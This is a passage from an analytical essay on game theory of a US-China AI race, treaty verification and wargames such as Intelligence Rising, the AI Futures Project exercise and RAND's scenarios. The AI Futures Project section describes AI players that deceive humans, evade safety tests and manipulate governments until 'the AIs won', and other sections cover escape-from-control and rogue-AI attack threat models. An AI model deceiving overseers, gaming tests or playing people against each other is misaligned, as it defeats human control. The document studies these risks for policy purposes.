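and suffers the cost *c*. If *g* is greater than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, restraint is stable as long as each country expects it of the other, although mutual acceleration is stable too.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so *g* is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared danger, *c*, is 1, the four payoffs are *T* = 7, *C* = 6, *P* = 5 and *S* = 3, and a country does better by cheating whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, they are *T* = 5, *C* = 6, *P* = 3 and *S* = 1, and each country prefers to match what the other does. Without detection, the trust that a country needs is *g*/*c*, the gain from racing divided by the shared danger. That is two thirds when *c* is 3 and one third when *c* is 6.

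In this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always do the same, however large the danger, because the rival's acceleration already exposes both countries to all of it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racers created more danger than one. In Intelligence Rising they do, because the safety rolls are separate, so a player who cared enough about the extra risk would hold back even if a rival was about to deploy.

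In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the dangers of a race to superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, outweigh the benefits of winning. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race. A country would feel forced to race only if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its maker if it escaped control. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Because these dangers grow with the military advantage, Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, a situation they call a trust dilemma.

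They also give an example of how such a preference can still end in a race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. The United States then builds, because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for waiting. If inspections reduced the risk of a secret Chinese project to 5%, the United States would do better to wait.

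In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, written for the national security forum Just Security, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI, the most advanced systems, is the rational choice for each country. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that it is possible to limit the development and deployment of these systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Under the payoffs above, the first claim depends a good deal on the second, because restraint is rational for a country that fears the shared danger only if it is confident enough that its rival is also holding back.

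Root (2026) is less hopeful in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a single round between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the countries end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only once he includes dangers that accumulate and threaten the whole system, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and the spread of the technology.

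These writers largely agree that restraint becomes possible when both countries have enough to fear from the race. They disagree about whether both countries do, and mathematics can't settle that. The two governments may also see the risks differently. If one of them cares mostly about winning, it will break an agreement that nobody can check. If the other government realises this, it will race too, however much it fears the danger. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side is worried and knows that the other is worried too.

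### What a promise is worth

*A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) quoted David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, on making a deal about AI with China: "we don't have trust and we can't verify." If he is right on both points, *r* is low and *q* is zero, and either set of numbers leads to a race. China could promise to comply, but economists would call that promise cheap talk, meaning a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check.

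Suppose that the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that China intends to comply. An honest Chinese government would promise to do so. A dishonest one would make the same promise, because a cheat does better if its rival complies. Even where the danger outweighs the prize, a cheat gets 7 from a rival who trusts it and 3 from one who does not. After hearing the promise, the United States should put the chance of honesty at

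(0.60 × 1)/(0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.60.

It has learned nothing, and 60% is still below the 75% that it needs.

A promise carries more information if it costs a cheat more than it costs an honest government. Suppose that China also has to let foreign visitors into its data centres, and that a dishonest government would agree to this only half of the time. If China agrees, the chance of honesty becomes

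0.60/(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.75,

which is just enough.

If both sides fear the danger and already trust each other almost enough, talk alone may help them choose restraint at the same time. A government that wins its rival's trust then does best by keeping its word, because that scores 8 and breaking it scores 7. If the prize outweighs the danger, however, the government does best by breaking its word.

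Breaking a public promise may also damage a government's reputation. Katzke and Futerman consider this a relatively weak deterrent, and doubt that any realistic commitment between states could matter enough when their survival is at stake. They are more optimistic about trust. They argue that if both states are rational and recognise this in each other, neither has a reason to defect, and verification may be needed only to start the agreement. I find this hard to reconcile with their model, in which racing is equally rational for a state that doubts its rival.

 

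Inspections would help more than promises, but they can also expose a country's secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is so rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country complies, but not so much that they endanger its security. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be manageable for superintelligence because the project would need data centres too large to hide, though better algorithms or training spread over many sites could remove that need. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, they point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets.

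### Why the last turn is dangerous

If an agreement lasts for many turns, a player who cheats also risks losing the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose two players face the first set of payoffs in every turn. If either cheats, the other finds out at the end of the turn, and both race for the rest of the game. After each turn, the game continues with probability *w*.

A player who cheats now gains 3, by getting 10 instead of 7. In every later turn, the player loses 4, by getting 3 instead of 7. The expected number of later turns is *w*/(1 − *w*), so complying is at least as good when

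4*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 3,

which means that *w* must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. If inspectors catch a cheat only with probability *q* in each turn, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the condition becomes

*q* ≥ 0.75 × (1 − *w*)/*w*.

When the game has a 90% chance of continuing, inspectors need to catch only 8% of cheats to deter cheating. At a 75% chance they need to catch 25%, and at 50% they need to catch 75%. Below 43%, even perfect detection at the end of the turn comes too late to deter anyone.

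In a turn that everyone knows is the last, *w* is zero and the players cheat. One turn earlier, they can foresee that both will cheat in the last turn whatever they do now. Neither can reward or punish the other, so they cheat in the second-to-last turn too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. This can happen even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end. If they know that it cannot go beyond six turns, they can reason back from the sixth.

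Few people reason back through a whole game like this, but the incentive in the last turn is easy to see. Intelligence Rising has four to six turns, and the technology tree shows how close each team is to transformative AI. Players made hurried agreements in the endgame and often broke them, as we would expect from the theory. But this doesn't prove that the players cared more about the prize than the danger. With the second set of payoffs, nobody has a reason in the last turn to cheat on a rival who complies, but players who distrust each other will still cheat.

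Nobody knows when a real race would end, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI may arrive in any round with a fixed probability. Cooperation is easier to sustain in this version if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings good returns in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues note that the chance of a breakthrough may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, the chance of another round (*w*) falls as AI advances, and an agreement would become more fragile as the danger grew. Cooperation also depends on the threat of punishment, which works only if countries can detect cheating.

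Root's result suggests that repetition doesn't always help. It can do harm, for example, when a lead carries over from round to round. A country that cheats early then benefits in every later round, and its rival may never be able to catch up and punish it.

### How much should rivals know about each other?

In the models so far, players either comply or cheat, but a real developer can also become slightly less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

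In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works; otherwise there is a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

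Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth the level of safety times *e*. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

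(*ε*/*µ*) × safety × *e* = *ε*/*n*,

so safety = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With *µ* = 1 and the greatest enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take every precaution and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust between teams or merging them into joint projects would help. These changes reduce the temptation to cut corners, but teams would still face that temptation under a treaty that left their enmity in place.

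Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and *µ* = 2, the model's formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everybody knows everybody's. A leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. Ignorance is always safest in this model, though public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill.

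An inspector could in principle confirm that a rival has kept the agreement without revealing how good its researchers are, so this is not in itself an argument against inspections. Katzke and Futerman describe the ideal inspection as one that shows compliance and nothing else. In practice, an inspector who counts chips to check a limit on training also learns something about how close the rival is.

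Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes almost the opposite view of information. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. They therefore assume the worst, build up their own forces, and may decide to strike before they fall behind. She compares this to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development could shorten the uncertain period. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

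Kreps's argument assumes that governments can watch each other's progress through published tests, computing capacity and similar signs. She admits that this openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She suggests that countries take small steps that others can verify, such as tracking computing power and energy use. Much of the stability she hopes for therefore depends on transparency, which a fast but secret race would lack. A fast race also leaves countries less time to benefit from cooperating, which makes an agreement harder to sustain.

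Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners and the consequences will get worse as AI improves. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar assumption, that each team reduces its safety in response to the rest. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to being right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and there is less reason to accept extra risk to shorten it further.

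### Promises after victory

A leader could also try to calm its rivals by promising to share the benefits of transformative AI and respect their independence. Suppose the rivals believed the promise, and it raised the payoff for being left behind from 0 to 2. In the case where the danger outweighs the prize, the trust each side needs without inspections would then fall from 75% to 50%. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the promise would reduce enmity.

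But the leader has to keep this promise after it has won. Suppose it then gets 10 by keeping everything and 8 by sharing. The others can make it share only if they can impose a penalty of at least 2. In the earlier calculations, detection deterred cheating because the victims could go back to racing. They no longer have that option once the winner has a decisive advantage, even if inspectors discover the broken promise at once.

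The others can see this in advance, so they may not believe even a sincere leader. The leader may also be unable to guarantee what its successors will do, as American elections in Intelligence Rising showed. This helps explain why teams that were behind sometimes started a war over a system nobody had finished. Citizens could face the same problem at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, whatever they had promised about democracy.

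The problem is more serious if winning the race would make a country safe from retaliation. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles, so even a country that was far ahead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the losers would keep some power to punish a broken promise and have less reason to attack early. Katzke and Futerman assume the opposite, that superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence.

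Rivals could also try to avoid having a winner. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is, because cooperation can help both superpowers get transformative AI at around the same time and so preserve the balance of power. Neither would then have to rely on the other's generosity, but each would still need to know throughout that the other was not secretly pulling ahead.

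## When have players managed to slow down?

In Intelligence Rising, some players paused before anyone had built transformative AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often led to a better ending. Players had the best chance when they began building trust in the early turns and then rigorously verified their agreement.

No team in the same 43 games held back once it was ready to deploy, but that decision is different from pausing early. A team that pauses early gives up some research but can rejoin the race if the agreement fails. Holding back with a finished system means giving up a victory that may be one roll away and that a rival may take instead. The team may also have no promise that the others will wait. Players who want to avoid a rushed deployment therefore need to slow down before anyone can deploy.

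A pause can also improve the odds of the last roll. Under the illustrative odds given earlier, three hurried teams whose systems each have an 80% chance of being safe have a 51% chance of a good ending. That rises to 95% if they use the pause for safety research and then deploy a single system with a 95% chance of being safe.

The facilitators did not count how often a pause helped, and pauses may not fully explain the better outcomes. Groups that can agree on a pause may be more patient than others, or more worried about AI, so their games might have ended better even without one.

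Governments usually had to nationalise their companies or form partnerships with them before they could cooperate with other governments. In the Singapore game, the American government had done neither and could not stop Alphabet from breaking the agreement.

### Guarantees of autonomy

Many of the wars in Intelligence Rising began because a state that was behind expected its rival to dominate it forever. Players could weaken this motive by agreeing that whoever built transformative AI first would leave the other side's government and values alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the best outcomes often required such guarantees. After four years of running the game, they had also become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

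A guarantee can prevent an attack even if the weaker state doubts that its rival will keep it. Suppose the weaker state values a war now at 2, domination by its rival at 0, and independence beside a much stronger rival at 5. If it thinks the rival will keep the guarantee with probability *b*, waiting is worth 5*b*, so it has no reason to attack as long as *b* is at least 0.4. Without a guarantee, it might put its chance of staying independent at 10%, which makes waiting worth only 0.5 and war the better choice.

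The winner could still break its word once nobody could punish it. The facilitators acknowledge that such agreements are hard to draft and that researchers have barely studied them. One answer is to leave the weaker side with something it can use if the stronger side cheats. A detailed plan for a real pause also includes this idea.

### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind that plan, also runs a tabletop exercise and helps other groups to do the same. It forecasts the future of AI and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up sharply within a few years.

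The players take roles such as the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, Europe, and the people who work on AI safety. Another player acts for the AIs. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll usually settles whether an advanced system is safe, but here the AI player draws a set of goals and pursues them through the game. The goals may be aligned with what people want, misaligned, or a mixture. The AI player can therefore be an opponent or an ally, and can bargain with the other players and deceive them.

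The exercise starts late in the race. One game began about nine months before superintelligence, so players had hardly any time for the early trust-building that helped players of Intelligence Rising.

A participant in two of these games later compared them. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even its economic partners, such as Brazil, were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

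In the second game, China's government was the cautious and competent one. It considered both a human catastrophe and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The United States and its companies behaved roughly as the players thought they would in reality. China tried to get a pause but failed, and the AIs won easily.

The AIs in the second game wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs would have avoided anyway, so the companies found nothing. Everyone important soon had AI advisers, and the AIs used each conflict between humans to advance their own goals. This made rivalry between the governments dangerous in a way that the dice in Intelligence Rising do not represent, because the AIs could play people off against each other. The participant was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the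 game.

In one game, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. An attack can reduce computing power for a while, but unlike an agreement, it gives everyone a reason to fight over the replacement chips.

These were single games, and the account of them comes from one participant, which limits what we can conclude from them. The scenarios also specified in advance which government would be cautious, so the games show what might happen if a real government wanted a pause, but not how likely one is to want it. One of the organisers thought the Chinese team could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier, and wanted to replay the scenario to see whether China could win.

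### Why the leader's caution matters more

The two governments would have fared very differently if the talks failed. The United States had more computing power and would probably win the race if it accepted some risk that AIs would take over. China would probably lose, so it was happy to accept almost any pause the United States proposed that gave it a share of the future. But when China proposed a pause, it had little to offer if the United States didn't care about the risk of a takeover.

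To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning the race and the winner gets all the benefits of superintelligence. A race carries a 40% risk that AIs take over and neither country gets anything, while a pause lowers this risk to 10%.

Racing is then worth 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of the benefits to the United States, on average. If a deal gives it a share *s*, the deal is worth 0.90*s*, so it should accept when

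*s* ≥ 0.54/0.90 = 60%.

For China, racing is worth 0.60 × 0.10 = 6%, so it should accept any share of at least 0.06/0.90 ≈ 7%. That would leave up to 93% for the United States.

A government that doesn't believe in the danger sees no safety benefit in a pause, so it demands a share equal to its chance of winning, which is 90% for the United States and 10% for China.

| Which government fears the race | Smallest share the United States accepts | Largest share China would leave it |
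|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 93% |
| Only the United States | 60% | 90% |
| Only China | 90% | 93% |
| Only China, and the United States thinks delay would cost it 5% of the benefits | 95% | 93% |

There is plenty of room for a deal if the United States is worried about the danger, even if China is not, but almost none if only China is worried. In that case, even a small loss from delay rules out a deal. The United States is ahead and would have to give up a likely victory, so its view of the danger matters more than China's.

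China would have more leverage in a closer race. If each country had an even chance of winning and only China feared the danger, the United States would accept 50% and China would let the United States have up to 67%. A country that is falling behind should therefore negotiate early, before its fallback gets worse, and the Chinese team in the second game had nine months to do so.

The example doesn't address whether the countries would keep their promises. A share is worth accepting only if the other country can't take it back later, and each country also has to know that the other has paused.

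### Writing a pause and finding that nobody could check it

Researchers can also test an agreement by writing down how it would come about. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which appeared by October 2025, recommends this for any major AI proposal. The writer describes a plausible future in which the policy makes the world better, and asks at every step what would happen next. An important check is whether everyone in the story is still acting in their own interest. For example, countries that have just signed a treaty would probably look for ways out of it. The group values its tabletop exercise for a similar reason, because each player follows the incentives of a role and quickly notices opportunities that a single writer might miss.

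In a scenario of its own, the group wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could program better than the best people. While writing this part, the researchers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. The problem also changed which real-world policies they thought most urgent.

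Players of Intelligence Rising can miss this difficulty. When a government spends an action on inspections, the facilitator makes cheating harder from then on. Nobody has to explain what the inspectors would look at or whether the equipment they need has been built.

### What Plan A proposes

The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo and his five co-authors present it as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

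Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan simply assumes that the American government is wise and far-sighted, while every other government follows its own interests and tries to thwart the United States when that benefits it. This is close to the set-up of the game that the humans won. Under the plan, China agrees partly because it shares some of the fears, and partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

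The two countries distrust each other, so the paper proposes a deal designed to be safe to sign even with a partner determined to cheat. It starts with the chips that AI runs on. Both governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which come from a small number of factories. They would then use sales records and similar evidence to find existing chips, and move almost all of them to licensed data centres where each side can inspect the other's work. The paper estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

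They assume that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them for the most dangerous military project it can manage. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could give China a decisive advantage. A hidden project could steal better algorithms more easily than chips, so the plan tries to make progress depend more on computing power and less on algorithms.

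AI development continues under the plan, but the two countries set a shared limit on what AIs may be able to do, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, and use AIs at that level, inside guarded data centres, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. The authors considered a longer delay but worried that the agreement would break down first. Alexander gives two precedents: Russia and the United States kept limits on nuclear weapons for decades, though the last of these treaties lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

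In a July 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that under the plan the American government would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to join. A summary of the interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, also describes how the plan would protect each side if the deal collapsed. Any computing power built after the signing would be easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war.

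This is one way to give the weaker side leverage if the other side cheats. If neither country can keep what it gained under the agreement, neither gains much by leaving. But Canada and Mongolia would have to agree, and Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it could also make a crisis more dangerous. A government that fears for its data centres may strike first, or may destroy the other side's after a false alarm.

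Friedman objects mainly to the bargain itself. The plan gives China access to research and time to catch up, and he thinks Washington would find these concessions unacceptable. A deal that kept a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In his view, verification can't help if there are no terms that both sides would accept. In the example above, this means that the United States would hold out for 90% or more, whatever anyone told it about the danger. The objection would be much weaker if a future American government became frightened enough, but the plan assumes that fear without explaining how it would arise.

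Friedman reports that they individually give the plan between a 3% and 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement, once signed, would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant (0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.52).

Other critics found gaps in the terms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan contains only half a deal. The plan describes in detail how the governments would make computing visible to each other, but includes no procedure for deciding what to allow. They could confirm every fact about each other's data centres and still disagree about when to raise the ceiling.

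Another dispute concerns algorithms. In an online discussion, a reader wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other, because somebody might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, where inspections of large data centres would not catch it. The AI Futures Project replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter measures if they had political support. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew an efficient method, each could run it without the other's knowledge. A member of the team that helped to publish the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms advance, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years. The project also describes a longer halt, Plan S, which it says might even be better than Plan A.

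### What inspectors could check in 2026

Inspectors would have to establish that the declared data centres do only what the agreement allows, which they can do by examining those sites. They would also have to show that there are no undeclared data centres, and for that they have no known site to examine.

Computing power is the easiest thing to look for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, explains that the most advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and that the chips sit in large buildings that are much easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A country can search for these buildings by satellite without permission. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would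 cost less than 10 billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Accounting for chips is possible now, but the existing records have a large gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, counting each chip by its power relative to Nvidia's H100. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. In one version of its analysis, Plan A assumes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The smuggled chips alone could supply a project of that size. China might declare them under a treaty, but American inspectors could not rely on sales records to confirm that it had declared them all.

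Physical inspections could also start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Chips could instead report their own location, but many technical methods of this kind are not yet feasible. Inspectors also need to know whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, and a count shows only where the chips are.

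The most detailed design for this is in the working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), which proposes devices called network taps to record the traffic between chips. The operator has to commit to a record of all the work the chips have done, so that nobody can alter it later. Inspectors choose some of the entries at random and repeat those computations on separate machines, in a sealed room with no outside connection. If the results match, the inspectors know the operator told the truth about those entries, and the operator's secrets stay in the room. The system could work with existing chips, but it isn't ready for laboratory testing yet.

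Random sampling makes such checks affordable. If 1% of the entries are false and the inspectors check 300, they will find at least one false entry with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The number of checks needed is the same for any large data centre. But honest operators also make mistakes. If a technical fault made one honest entry in a thousand fail the test, 300 checks would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). If the two sides treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about this kind of monitoring, therefore proposes that they agree in advance how to investigate a failed check, with more disclosure at each step until they know whether it was an error or a violation.

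Alexander expected the monitoring technology for Plan A to need one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, concluded that verifying AI work in large data centres could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Few people are making that effort so far. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 researchers and engineers met at a workshop in 2026 to plan the work, and describes the present effort as far from adequate. Friedman notes that Plan A's own assessment lists core tasks, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. The think tank IFP has recommended that the American government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that somebody build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

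Whistleblowers need no new equipment, and they can report a hidden project that inspectors would never visit. Kokotajlo names legal protection for them, together with chip tracking, as a good next step. Amodo, a company that works on verification, wants to combine technical checks with whistleblowers, intelligence and audits. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project of 500 people would then have about a 92% chance of being reported that year, but a project of 20 would have only about a 10% chance. The chance of a report also depends on what happens to people who make one, and a law passed in Washington could do little to protect an engineer in a secret Chinese project.

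## What do exercises with security experts show about distrust between the United States and China?

Government officials would have to decide whether to believe what inspectors and whistleblowers found, and what to do next. RAND has studied how Americans with experience of such decisions reason about AGI. In its Day After AGI exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. No one plays China, which appears only in the briefings.

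In these exercises, one government deliberates about a rival that nobody plays. The exercises can show how distrust affects the advice a president might receive, but not whether an agreement would hold, because there is no second party to keep or break it. Intelligence Rising does have a Chinese team, which can refuse an offer, accept it, or accept it and cheat.

### How the Day After AGI exercises work

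A session takes two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The participants ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and they advise the president again. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the game doesn't show how Beijing would have responded to the first recommendation.

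RAND's researchers chose crisis scenarios because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to incidents. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with about 13 people per session and more than 1,400 hours of play in total.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

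Participants disagreed about what to recommend, in large part because they disagreed about whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China.

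Participants playing the same government also made different recommendations depending on which danger concerned them most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance. Predd and colleagues don't report how many participants supported cooperation or what terms they had in mind.

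In game theory terms, the participants disagreed about whether the prize outweighs the danger. A model that gives the United States a single set of payoffs leaves out this disagreement, which might be resolved differently after an election or under new advisers.

The link between beliefs and advice doesn't prove that the beliefs came first. Someone who already favours confrontation with China may find it easier to believe in a decisive first-mover advantage. To test whether the belief affects the advice, researchers could give some groups an intelligence report that the advantage would last and others a report that rivals would soon catch up.

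The participants also had to decide which technical claims to trust. China's 12-month deadline might have been unrealistic, and the American company had an obvious interest in claiming to have reached AGI. The participants therefore wanted the government to be able to assess AI progress at home and abroad. If the government could not tell whether an American company was exaggerating, it would have even more trouble judging a Chinese company's claims.

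Many of the practical suggestions would have accelerated the race. Participants often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

### Robot Insurgency and the question of who attacked

In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 members.

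The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The participants have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible.

All four groups discussed whether China was behind the attack. If it was, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, one that nobody controlled, they thought the United States and China would have to work together quickly to lock down networks before it spread.

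The participants regarded these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation on computer security. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

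A week later in the scenario, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems worldwide. Participants in all four runs now considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital. They wished the two governments had already set up a private back channel for this kind of emergency. A government that had spent the week preparing for war with China would have a hard time opening one.

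The scenario makes this change of course easier than in reality, because the briefing states who was responsible. Real governments might disagree about the evidence. Since the attacks are worldwide, a Chinese committee might be asking at the same moment whether the Americans were behind them. Suppose each government independently has an 80% chance of correctly blaming a rogue AI. The chance that both are right is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. If they shared evidence they trusted, they would be more likely to agree.

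An agreement to slow AI progress would raise a similar problem. If inspectors found a forbidden training run, the other side would want to know whether the government had ordered it, a company had hidden it from the government, or somebody had made a mistake. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted a quick way to find out whose AI had attacked and whether the attack was deliberate. Smith and colleagues list these abilities among those the United States should develop, but China would have little reason to accept an American investigation it could not check.

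RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. Four sessions are enough to show that every group had trouble with attribution, but too few to estimate how often a real committee would blame China.

### When the scenario makes China the attacker

In some exercises, the designers decide in advance who is to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026, with players who included former federal officials. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated influence campaign in the United States that exploits anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about AI safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

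The players, acting as government policymakers, struggled to identify those responsible in time to respond. They had trouble distinguishing protest from foreign influence, or either of these from cyber intrusions and physical attacks. They found that China's messages worked because recipients already distrusted the government and the AI companies, not because the messages were convincing.

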